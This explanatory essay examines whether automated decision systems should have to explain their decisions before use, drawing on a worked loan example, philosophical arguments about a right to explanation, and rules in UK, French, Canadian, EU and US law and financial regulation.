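# Should automated systems have to explain their decisions before they may be used?

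## What would it mean to require an explanation before a system may decide?

An explanation requirement would let an organisation use an automated system for certain decisions only if the system can explain them to a stated standard. The proposals concern decisions with serious effects on people, such as whether a bank lends, what a medical scan shows, or how likely a defendant is to offend again. Computers have helped with decisions like these for decades, mostly by following rules that people wrote. In machine learning, a program instead adjusts itself to patterns in past cases. In deep learning, information passes through many layers of calculation in a neural network, and even the developers cannot always tell which factors led to a result. Supporters of a requirement think that nobody should be subject to a serious decision that no one can explain. Opponents answer that the rule would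 keep useful systems from people who need them, and that a system can explain a decision well and still be wrong.

### The 2018 proposal and the government's reply

The clearest statement of the idea is in *AI in the UK*, an April 2018 report by the UK House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". It accepted that where nobody could yet get a thorough explanation out of a deep neural network, developers might have to hold it back from particular uses until someone found another solution.

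The committee addressed the loss of accuracy in a separate, narrower recommendation. It argued that in some safety-critical settings, regulators must be able to insist on more transparent kinds of AI "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". It did not attach that caveat to the general bar, although holding back neural networks would also sacrifice accuracy wherever they are the most accurate tool available. The committee called a system "transparent" if experts can see how it was put together, for instance by reading its source code. They may still be unable to say why it reached a particular decision, because the code does not include the data that went in. For citizens and consumers, the committee mostly preferred what it called explainability, which requires a system to be able to set out the information and logic behind its decisions.

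Not all the witnesses wanted a rule of this kind. A group from the University of Edinburgh thought deep learning "completely unintelligible" and concluded that the state should instead license critical systems that pass standardised tests, regardless of how they work internally.

In its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), published in June, the UK government agreed that transparency was important but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter the development of AI, and that for deep learning it could be "prohibitively difficult". The health department had the most specific objection. It said that many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, so the recommendation could disrupt programmes already under way and deny patients part of their care. The department preferred techniques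 that "mitigate or bypass the black box problem", and named counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change, and accounts of how much weight an algorithm gives each input. In the Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018), Lord Clement-Jones, the committee's chairman, complained of "only qualified acceptance" from the department.

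The two sides disagreed more about the standard an explanation must meet than about the principle of requiring one. A list of input weights is an explanation of sorts, but the committee never defined "full and satisfactory", so it is unclear whether such a list would qualify. It asked a new public body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to produce guidance with other expert organisations. The missing definition matters more now than it did in 2018, when the difficulty was getting any usable account out of a neural network. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write fluent reasons for almost any answer on request. A system can therefore easily "generate" an explanation, and the effect of the requirement depends almost entirely on what makes one satisfactory.

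Scholars still defend versions of the idea. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, a paper from July 2026, treats reasons that ordinary people can understand as a first-order requirement, alongside accuracy and safety. This requirement is milder than the Lords' version because it does not demand that anyone be able to analyze every output in detail.

### The vocabulary, with a loan as the example

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant with a formula:

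Score = 30 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 36,000 and one missed payment gets 30 + 18 − 10 = 38, so the lender refuses the loan.

An *explanation* is an account of how or why the system produced its output. For this applicant, the explanation is that income added 18 points to a base of 30, the missed payment took away 10, and the total fell below 50.

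A *justification* is an account of why the output is right under the rules or evidence that should govern it. The lender might argue that people who score below 50 default too often for it to lend to them responsibly, and that the law allows it to judge them on income and payment history. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes a similar distinction, in which an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision and a justification shows that the decision is "right" and "just", but it treats the explanation as one part of the justification. One reason to keep the two separate is that the lender could explain its arithmetic perfectly and still be unable to defend the number 10 in the formula. Another is that the lender could discover, a week after the refusal, that the applicant had hidden large debts, which would help to justify the refusal even though they played no part in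 causing it.

Writers on credit law sometimes care more about justifying a decision than explaining it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) calls for a logical argument that connects the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and that the lender can present to both the applicant and supervisory bodies. It also says the account of the facts and provisions should be "convincing". That word is risky in a standard because people can find an account convincing when it is wrong.

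The lender's formula is an *interpretable model*, meaning that a person can follow the whole calculation, in this case by hand. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The paper also distinguishes understanding how a system decides in general from knowing which variables settled one case. The loan formula makes both possible, which is rare among the systems people argue about.

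Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network trained on a million old loans. Nobody can follow the network's calculation, so the lender runs a second program, which examines the refusal and reports that the missed payment counted most. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account produced separately after an opaque model has given its output.

The second program's explanation of the first may be wrong. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. If the network relied on the applicant's postcode, the report about the missed payment is unfaithful, however sensible it looks. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which different explanation methods gave contradictory accounts of which inputs mattered for the same output, and on that basis questions whether such explanations reflect the real process or only rationalise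 it afterwards.

*Persuasiveness* is how much an explanation increases people's acceptance of the output, whether the output is right or wrong. Suppose the lender tests two letters. One shows the arithmetic, and the other refers to "a comprehensive assessment of your financial resilience" but gives no figures. If fewer people dispute their refusals after reading the second letter, it is more persuasive, even though it contains almost no information about the decision.

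*Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Suppose another applicant, also with one missed payment, earns 63,000, but a clerk typed 36,000. The formula gives a score of 38 instead of 51.5, and the system refuses a loan that the lender should have approved. A loan officer who reads the score, finds the arithmetic correct and lets the refusal stand has overrelied on the system. The explanation is faithful because it describes exactly how the formula got from the wrong income to the wrong decision, but it helps only if the officer checks the income against the applicant's payslips.

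### A bar, an incentive or a duty

People who say that AI "must explain itself" may mean any of three rules, which differ most in what happens when a system fails.

The Lords committee proposed a bar on use. A system that cannot explain its decisions would not be allowed to make them, even if it is accurate. Lord Clement-Jones returned to the idea in September 2024 with the *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*. Clause 8 would forbid a public authority to use a system if contracts, technical measures or intellectual property rights limit the authority's ability to assess or monitor individual outputs or overall performance. This is looser than the committee's 2018 wording, because an authority that can test and monitor a system properly might satisfy clause 8 even if the system gives no reasons. The bill reached the House of Commons, but the UK Parliament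 did not list it as an Act in September 2025.

An incentive is a gentler approach, in which the regulator allows both kinds of system but supervises the explainable one less. For example, it might let the lender with the formula report once a year but require the lender with the neural network to pay for an outside audit before launch. An opaque system then costs more but remains legal, so a developer who thinks the extra accuracy is worth the audit can still use one.

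A duty to explain after each decision gives the affected person a claim but leaves the system in use. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists further duties due to take effect in Colorado from January 2027 and for many high-risk systems in the European Union from December 2027. A lender that fails to give specific reasons breaks the law in that case but may go on using its model. Such a duty can be quite specific. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly, *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, proposed a free, personalised explanation in plain language that identifies which of the person's data probably influenced the decision, or a counterfactual showing what change would have produced a better result.

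A duty to explain can also act as a bar on use. Clause 5 of the Clement-Jones bill would make a public authority arrange "a meaningful and personalised explanation" for affected people no later than the day it starts using a system, so an authority that could not do so could not lawfully start.

A bar also raises a problem of timing, because an authority that approves a system in advance has to judge explanations for decisions the system has not yet made. It can look only at the general method and at samples. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, told the House of Lords committee that people can sometimes explain the decision process before anyone uses the system, and can sometimes discover it only afterwards, by testing how the system performs in the same circumstances. He wanted any law on transparency to specify which of the two it requires. He thought a lack of advance transparency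 might be tolerable where the benefits to society are large and money can compensate for the losses, but that the law should require transparency where fundamental rights are at risk.

British law has since moved away from banning significant decisions made by a machine alone. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules, and the main change took effect in February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, summarises the regulator's view of it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include giving people "information about decisions" that concern them, but the Act's list does not use the word "explanation".

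### Who has to understand it

The committee recognised that no single explanation would suit everybody. An investigator asking why a self-driving car crashed wants a different and far more detailed answer than an owner asking why it took a certain route. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the committee that giving everyone all the information could do harm, and that users need information they can access, understand to some extent and criticise. Three audiences matter most for an explanation requirement.

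The authority that approves or inspects a system cares about its behaviour over thousands of cases. It would want the lender's whole formula, the reason for the cut-off at 50 and the record of who repaid. Canadian financial regulators have begun to ask for something like this. In July 2026, banks and insurers there had less than a year to prove how their AI makes decisions (Friesen, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, 2026).

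The supervisor is the person who sees an output and can still overrule it, like the loan officer with the mistyped income. They have perhaps a few minutes and need to know only whether that particular output is wrong. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is written with supervisors in mind. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it properly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a short document to accompany each explanation and state its limits. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that the realistic aim is for the people who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it, and that nobody should expect the system to explain its own reasoning.

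The affected person sees one decision, usually once it is final, and wants to know whether to dispute it or what to change before applying again. A lender's full repayment statistics would be of little use to a refused loan applicant, but a plain statement of the income and number of missed payments on file might be enough to expose a mistake.

A rule written for one of these audiences can fail the others, and a fully automated decision has no supervisor at the moment the system makes it. Under the 2025 Act, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the Lords committee in its 2018 inquiry that few highly significant decisions were of this type and that systems more often supported a human decision-maker, for example in detecting child abuse. When a system does decide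 alone, an explanation can help only beforehand, when an authority examines the system, or afterwards, when somebody complains. If the lender's computer sends out refusals without an officer, the applicant who earns 63,000 gets the loan only by reading the letter, noticing the wrong income and objecting.

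## Why might people be owed reasons for a decision made by a machine?

Hardly anyone disputes that catching errors, such as the loan applicant's mistyped income, is a good reason to explain decisions. Some philosophers have also argued that people are owed explanations even when the decision is correct and nobody wants to appeal.

### Contesting mistakes

People may be owed reasons because automated systems sometimes make mistakes. The person affected often has the facts that would prove a mistake, but cannot know which ones to send without knowing what the decision was based on. An organisation that owes people correct decisions therefore also owes them enough information to challenge mistakes.

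How much information someone needs to challenge a decision depends on the mistake. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, separates faulty or missing data from faulty reasoning. A list of the data is enough to show a person that the system had their income wrong. Someone who accepts all the data but denies that it justifies a refusal needs to know how the system reached the refusal from that data, and Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation in that case.

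Australia's "Robodebt" scheme relied on faulty reasoning. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, then demanded money back from people who seemed to have earned too much while claiming benefits. If a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six, their real income was 2,000 a fortnight during the season and zero afterwards. The system would count 1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights and calculate that the picker had claimed too much in the idle half of the year. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, notes that once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could use that general explanation to correct their debts, without a detailed account of their own case.

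Evidence of unfairness may sometimes be enough to challenge a decision, even without an explanation. Vredenburgh illustrates this objection with Kyle Behm, an American who applied for low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him and none explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that they were denied a job because of their credit score will probably not know what the employer thought the score indicated, or whether the employer was right.

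Robbins (2019) observes in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that a refused borrower may learn that their debt was too high for their income and still not know whether the ratio was bad enough to justify the refusal. Vredenburgh accepts this difficulty and wants institutions to provide free experts, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers. She also accepts that an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot appeal.

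### Planning and speaking up

Vredenburgh's own argument goes beyond errors and rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to the people in charge and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do neither, because he never learns the charge against him or the court's rules. Vredenburgh compares him to teachers in Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex, proprietary model for rating teachers in 2009. Some lost their jobs partly because of their ratings and could find nobody to tell them why.

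The argument runs as follows:

1. Some institutions have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them.
2. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can influence the rules, follow them and hold decision-makers to account.
3. People cannot do this without knowing the rules and the reasons for them.
4. Institutions can supply that knowledge at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to it.

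The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge. A true explanation of a complex model may be too complicated for anyone to use, a simple one may be false, and tailoring explanations to each person could cost too much. Vredenburgh settles for a high-level description of the rules and general facts about what tends to produce the outcome people want, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay.

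A simplified explanation can still be true. *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation*, a 2024 post on Cardiff University's blog, gives the example of explaining that a car engine died because the driver forgot the clutch, which is true although it leaves out nearly all the physics. Omissions matter only if they change what the person ought to do differently. This test is sensible, but an organisation may be unable to tell whether its explanation passes. If nobody has noticed that a lender's neural network relies heavily on postcodes, an applicant could follow the lender's honest advice to pay down debts and be refused again.

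Vredenburgh thinks a simplified account is not always enough. She concludes that when the stakes are high and the system hands out harms or entitlements, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply. For benefits, such as a job that many people want, she allows vaguer explanations as long as no competitor understands the criteria much better than the rest. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that the project can work, arguing that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

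### Power that the public can inspect

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the people a decision affects, but Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Even someone who uses power wisely needs the community's authorisation and must stay within limits. The community can authorise and limit power only if it can find out how that power is being used, so people who exercise power through a computer system must be able to explain the system.

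Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random. The town tells only the constables and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up a wrapper, neither the passer-by nor anyone else can tell whether the order comes from a constable or an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority, however good its intentions.

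Lazar wants explanations to be partly about the institution that uses the system. It should be able to show which rules the system applies, which data its developers trained it on, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, and who authorised the people responsible. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to follow all this, but the institution need not send an explanation with every decision. If publishing the explanation would let people game the system, the institution can give it to elected representatives in private. Lazar believes organisations could already meet these demands. He also wants developers, where possible, to build models that let people see how much each feature contributed to a result, which is harder.

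One response is that power needs only to be justified. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) defends this view for AI models, concluding that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Lazar holds that a good defence of the result does not show how the powerful reached it or whether they had any right to decide. It would be odd, for instance, to accept a secret court's conviction merely because the defendant turned out to be guilty.

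The argument is weaker when applied to private companies. Lazar would hold a platform that enforces copyright law for the state to much the same standards as a public body. A company that only trades with the community's permission must show that it has that permission, but it may not have to meet the procedural standards. An ordinary lender seems to be this second kind of company, so Lazar's argument may be weakest for loan refusals, the case that writers on explanation discuss most often.

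### Medicine without mechanisms

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against putting explanations first, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but did harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

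London concludes that when doctors know little about underlying causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate diagnostic system because doctors can understand it will miss more diseases and order more unnecessary tests. Buijsman reads this as a claim about justice as well as knowledge, according to which a procedure is just if it produces the right result often enough.

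London is right that patients do not need to know how a treatment works, but they are usually given reasons for it. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say that the patient has bipolar disorder and that lithium helped similar patients in trials. The patient can then question the diagnosis or ask for a different drug. With an opaque diagnostic system, the doctor may not know what in the scan led to the result. The system's good record is some justification for believing the result, but Robbins shows why a good record can be insufficient in a particular case. If the world's best heart surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, nobody would accept the surgeon's reputation as a reason for leaving it there.

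Lazar accepts London's point for medicine but denies that it extends far beyond it. Researchers can measure a medical system's accuracy in trials, patients in a well-run health service have grounds to trust their doctors, and both sides want the patient to recover. Outside medicine, these conditions often don't hold. A refused borrower never gets the chance to repay, so the lender cannot learn whether that refusal was a mistake. The lender's interests also differ from the borrower's.

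### Does the need for reasons depend on the decision?

Robbins thinks a decision needs an explanation when it could cause harm, whoever or whatever made it. When his daughter hits her brother, he asks her why, but he does not demand a justification when she suddenly starts to dance. He thinks principles requiring "explicable AI" are wrong to base the requirement on the use of AI. A rule that applied to every AI system would block useful tools for no good reason. One of his examples is a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and detected arrests 30 seconds faster on average.

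Robbins says that this system cannot cause harm, since any cardiac arrest it misses would have gone unnoticed without it. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might assume there is no arrest unless the system reports one, which seems to defeat his claim. His example of software that checks moles for cancer has a similar problem. He says that a positive result merely leads to a biopsy, but a false negative could leave a cancer untreated. So even if Robbins is right to separate decisions that need reasons from those that do not, it is hard to tell which are which.

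He also argues that machine learning should not be used for any decision that requires an explanation. To judge a system's explanation, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable. But anyone who knows that could write those considerations into an ordinary program, so machine learning would be redundant.

Robbins's argument works better against systems that find their own considerations among thousands of inputs than against systems that only weigh considerations people have chosen. A lender may know that income and missed payments are acceptable grounds without knowing whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by three points or ten. Machine learning can estimate the number from past loans, and the result can still be a formula that people can read.

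### Discipline, and the charge of a double standard

Giving reasons might also improve decisions that nobody challenges. People who expect to give reasons have to look for some before they decide, and may drop a decision they cannot defend. Colleagues can examine the reasons and correct bad habits. Buijsman suggests that people probably would not have kept up the effort of explaining high-stakes decisions if it did not help. That is a plausible guess about how the practice arose, but it does not measure the practice's effects.

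It is also unclear how the argument applies to machines. A scoring model does not become more careful because an applicant may ask for reasons, so that prospect can only discipline the people who build the model, choose to use it and answer for it. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) points out that giving someone's reasons assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which an opaque model does not have. It warns that people who mistake the output of explanation tools for reasons may rely on it too much.

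The more damaging objection is that people explain themselves badly too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because those critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill opposes this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, after reducing it to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent.

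Psychologists have found a good deal of evidence for the first premise. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, as an observer would, instead of looking inward and finding the real one.

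In a 2005 study of "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and explained the choice anyway, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had.

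Judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision, and people also seem to overrate how well they understand one another's decisions. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this mistaken belief helps explain why the public worries more about algorithms than about human decision-makers, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

These findings are good reason not to take a loan officer's account of their own motives at face value, but they have less bearing on whether the officer followed the lender's policy. Choosing between stockings or faces is a matter of taste, and the shoppers had no rule to apply or file to consult. Lazar similarly argues that institutions can explain decisions by showing the procedure, the evidence and the stated rationale, without access to anyone's private thoughts. An auditor can compare a loan officer's written reasons with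 the applicant's payslips even if the officer is wrong about their own motives.

The second premise is weaker still, because if humans and machines are equally opaque, one could just as well ask more of both. Günther and Kasirzadeh go further in *Algorithmic and human decision making* and defend a double standard. They give two arguments for it and identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher standard.

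Other writers give practical reasons for a stricter standard. Vredenburgh argues that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people because computer scientists have made algorithms easy to explain, although that helps only if the explanations are true. The scale at which algorithms are used seems a stronger reason. Lazar discusses COMPAS, a proprietary system that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend and informs decisions about detention before trial. One choice by the company about how to define fairness could affect defendants in dozens of jurisdictions, whereas a prejudiced judge does harm in only one courtroom.

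### Keeping the machine away from the final decision

Buijsman divides the arguments for explanation into outcome-based ones, that reasons lead to better decisions, and procedural ones, that people lose something when they cannot understand or influence a decision, even if the result would have been the same. Defenders of opaque systems usually rely on outcomes, and Buijsman tries to show that outcomes favor explanation instead.

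He mainly argues that a person often makes the final decision after seeing the system's output, so an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time when working alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, with 181 professional recruiters, those who used an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those who used a 75% accurate one.

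These experiments show that people can fail to benefit from accurate advice, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation tools have made little or no difference in tests. He thinks better ones would help, and cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task made the AI easier to check. For now, he proposes using opaque systems only to support decisions, without supplying their content.

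Buijsman gives the example of a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results that they understand. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists, and either could send a patient for further tests. Buijsman also describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. Employees judge all the others without AI advice, so someone can always explain a rejection.

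The insurer's system does replace the human decider for the claims it approves, but only a person may reject a claim. This suits insurance because customers have no complaint about being paid. It would suit parole much less well, since mistakenly releasing someone could endanger other people. Insurance customers can still have a smaller grievance, because if the system hardly ever approves their kind of claim, they wait longer for their money and nobody can tell them why.

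### A bar on use or an answer afterwards?

People's need to contest mistakes supports only a duty to explain decisions afterwards. They do not need to contest a decision until they receive it, and if the organisation cannot explain a refusal, it could have a person decide the case from scratch. People's need to plan supports publishing the rules in advance, because they cannot follow rules they learn about only after a refusal. On Vredenburgh's account, it also supports a bar on opaque procedures that distribute serious harms or entitlements.

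Lazar's argument also supports a condition on use, mainly that the organisation be able to account for its rules, data and authority. An organisation might meet this condition even if some individual outputs remain hard to explain. Lazar accepts that a sufficiently important goal can override the requirement. The argument from discipline could justify barring unexplained systems only where requiring reasons produces better decisions overall. Buijsman concedes that there is no outcome-based case against an opaque system that still gets better results despite all the problems with oversight and correction.

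None of these arguments justifies the House of Lords committee's proposal to bar any unexplained system that could substantially affect someone's life. The bar would cover systems used in cancer screening, where trials can show whether patients benefit. The case for a bar is much stronger when the state uses an opaque system to punish people or withhold what they are entitled to, especially if nobody can check later whether the decisions were right.

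## Where does the law already make explanation a condition of use?

French law comes closest to what the House of Lords committee wanted, but only for decisions that public bodies leave entirely to an algorithm. Other governments and regulators usually let an organisation use a system it cannot explain if it meets certain conditions, such as putting a person in charge of the decision or submitting the system for official review.

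### France's ban on rules that rewrite themselves

In 2018, the French parliament voted to let public bodies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council. They argued that "self-learning" algorithms could revise the rules they applied, so officials would not know which rules had produced a decision.

The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) but read it strictly. A public body must control its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain intelligibly and in detail to the person affected how the algorithm processed their case. The Conseil concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation cannot be the sole basis for a decision about an individual.

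Suppose a housing benefit office used a model that retrained itself every night on the latest claims. A family might qualify on Monday but not on Thursday, with the same income and rent, because the model had changed a threshold without any official's approval. The ruling bars the office from letting that model decide alone. The office could instead freeze the model and have officials test and approve each new version.

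Freezing the model might not be enough, because the office would still have to explain each decision in detail. The judges did not say whether a list of the most influential inputs would suffice. They also read the law as allowing an algorithm to apply only rules and criteria that the body using it has defined in advance. A benefits formula fits that description, but it is doubtful that a neural network that derived its own criteria from old cases does, even if an official approved the result.

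The body must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, describe the algorithm's main features. If doing so would harm a protected interest such as national security, the body may not let the algorithm decide alone, however simple it is. People can also appeal, and the official who hears the appeal may not rely only on the algorithm.

The ban does not apply when a person makes the final decision, although the body must generally still tell people about the algorithm. In April 2020, the Council considered the algorithms that some universities used to help rank applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform, after a students' union sought access to them. The judges noted that the law did not let a university base its decision on an algorithm alone, so the 2018 ban was not at issue. But they required each university to publish, after the admissions round, the criteria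 it had used and how far it had relied on algorithms. The universities kept their algorithms, and applicants got a general account too late to use it that year.

### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's federal government sets stricter requirements for automated systems when the stakes of their decisions are higher. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Before a department uses a system, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire used to assign the system an impact level from one to four.

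The department must also give people a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached a decision. In the original version, a web page about common results was enough at level one, but at levels three and four the department had to send an explanation with every refusal of a benefit or service. At those levels, a person also had to make the final decision.

A department that uses an opaque system for high-stakes decisions therefore mainly loses the option of fully automating them. Involving an official helps only if the official adds something to the system's recommendation. An official who simply accepts it may be able to say little more than that the system recommended it.

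The directive is a government policy, so a department that breaks it answers mainly to the Treasury Board. A refused applicant who wants a court to overturn the decision has to rely on the general law about fair procedure.

### Europe's postponed condition

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act applies to private companies as well. It requires the developer to inform the organisation that uses the system. For example, a firm that sells a credit-scoring model to lenders must make it transparent enough for them to interpret its scores and use them properly. The firm's instructions must cover the model's accuracy, its limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps to explain a score. Article 86 gives some affected people a separate right to an explanation.

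Those two words seem to permit a model with no such ability. The firm could argue that a lender who knows what a score of 38 means, and how often such scores are wrong, can interpret it without knowing how the model produced it. A regulator might reply that the lender cannot use a score properly without some idea of what produced it. The article does not define how much transparency is sufficient.

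If the regulator won that argument, the firm could not lawfully sell the model in the EU. Most developers will check their own compliance before launch, but national authorities will be able to fine a company or order it to withdraw a system.

They cannot do so yet. Developers of most high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed the duties. For AI used in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, they now begin on 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they begin on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

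### American medical software: explanation instead of review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. Many devices need its permission before anyone can sell them. In 2016, Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a device, so its developers need no such permission. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

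1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It works with medical information about the patient, or with general sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

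The fourth criterion requires an explanation, but software that fails it can still reach the market as a regulated device. The developer must then follow the device rules, which often means giving the FDA evidence that the software is safe and effective, so explanation takes the place of premarket review.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, describes how to meet the criterion. It recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, what information it needs, and how it was built and tested. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

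Two of the FDA's examples fail only the fourth criterion. One product suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports how well it performs. But clinicians cannot tell which patient information it considers, whether the results would hold for their patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The other ranks treatments for depression, using a database of clinical studies. It shows which patient information it uses but does not provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient.

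The FDA asks mostly for evidence about testing and for only a little about the individual recommendation. This is closer to a justification than to an explanation in the strict sense. A clinician could learn that a model performed well on similar patients and still not know how it weighed this patient's symptoms.

The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It says that urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. For example, software that estimates someone's future risk of heart problems from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid review. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device.

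The FDA's 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, and the revised guidance moves it to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the move leaves the overall approach unchanged and that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". The move does at least make the reasoning clearer, since an explanation is no safeguard if nobody has time to read it.

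This arrangement makes sense if clinicians examine recommendations and notice the bad ones. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but it does not generally require such tests. A developer could therefore avoid official review with an explanation that looks complete but rarely helps anyone spot a mistake. The risk may be growing because, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the January changes let companies sell more products without premarket review.

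Under the first criterion, a system that reads scans remains a device even if it explains its decisions perfectly, so the deep-learning diagnosis that worried the UK health department in 2018 would not qualify for the American exemption.

### Banks and insurers

Financial supervisors want explanations for a different reason. They worry that a bank or insurer will misjudge its risks and run out of money. For example, an insurer whose model underestimates how often certain drivers crash will charge them too little to cover their claims. If nobody understands the model, the error may go unnoticed until the insurer has lost money.

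Banks must also hold enough capital to absorb losses, and international rules let some of them calculate the amount with their own models. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets those rules, said that a "black box" that bank staff do not understand well "does not provide confidence" in the bank's ratings or its estimates of how likely borrowers are to default (quoted in Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, *Managing explanations*, 2025). The Committee's later rules relied less on staff understanding the models. It stopped banks from using the most advanced models for some kinds of risk and limited how far the others could reduce the capital a bank must hold.

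The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter. Its 2022 standards require a bank to treat an outside company's model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Many firms elsewhere would struggle to comply. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because other companies had supplied the models.

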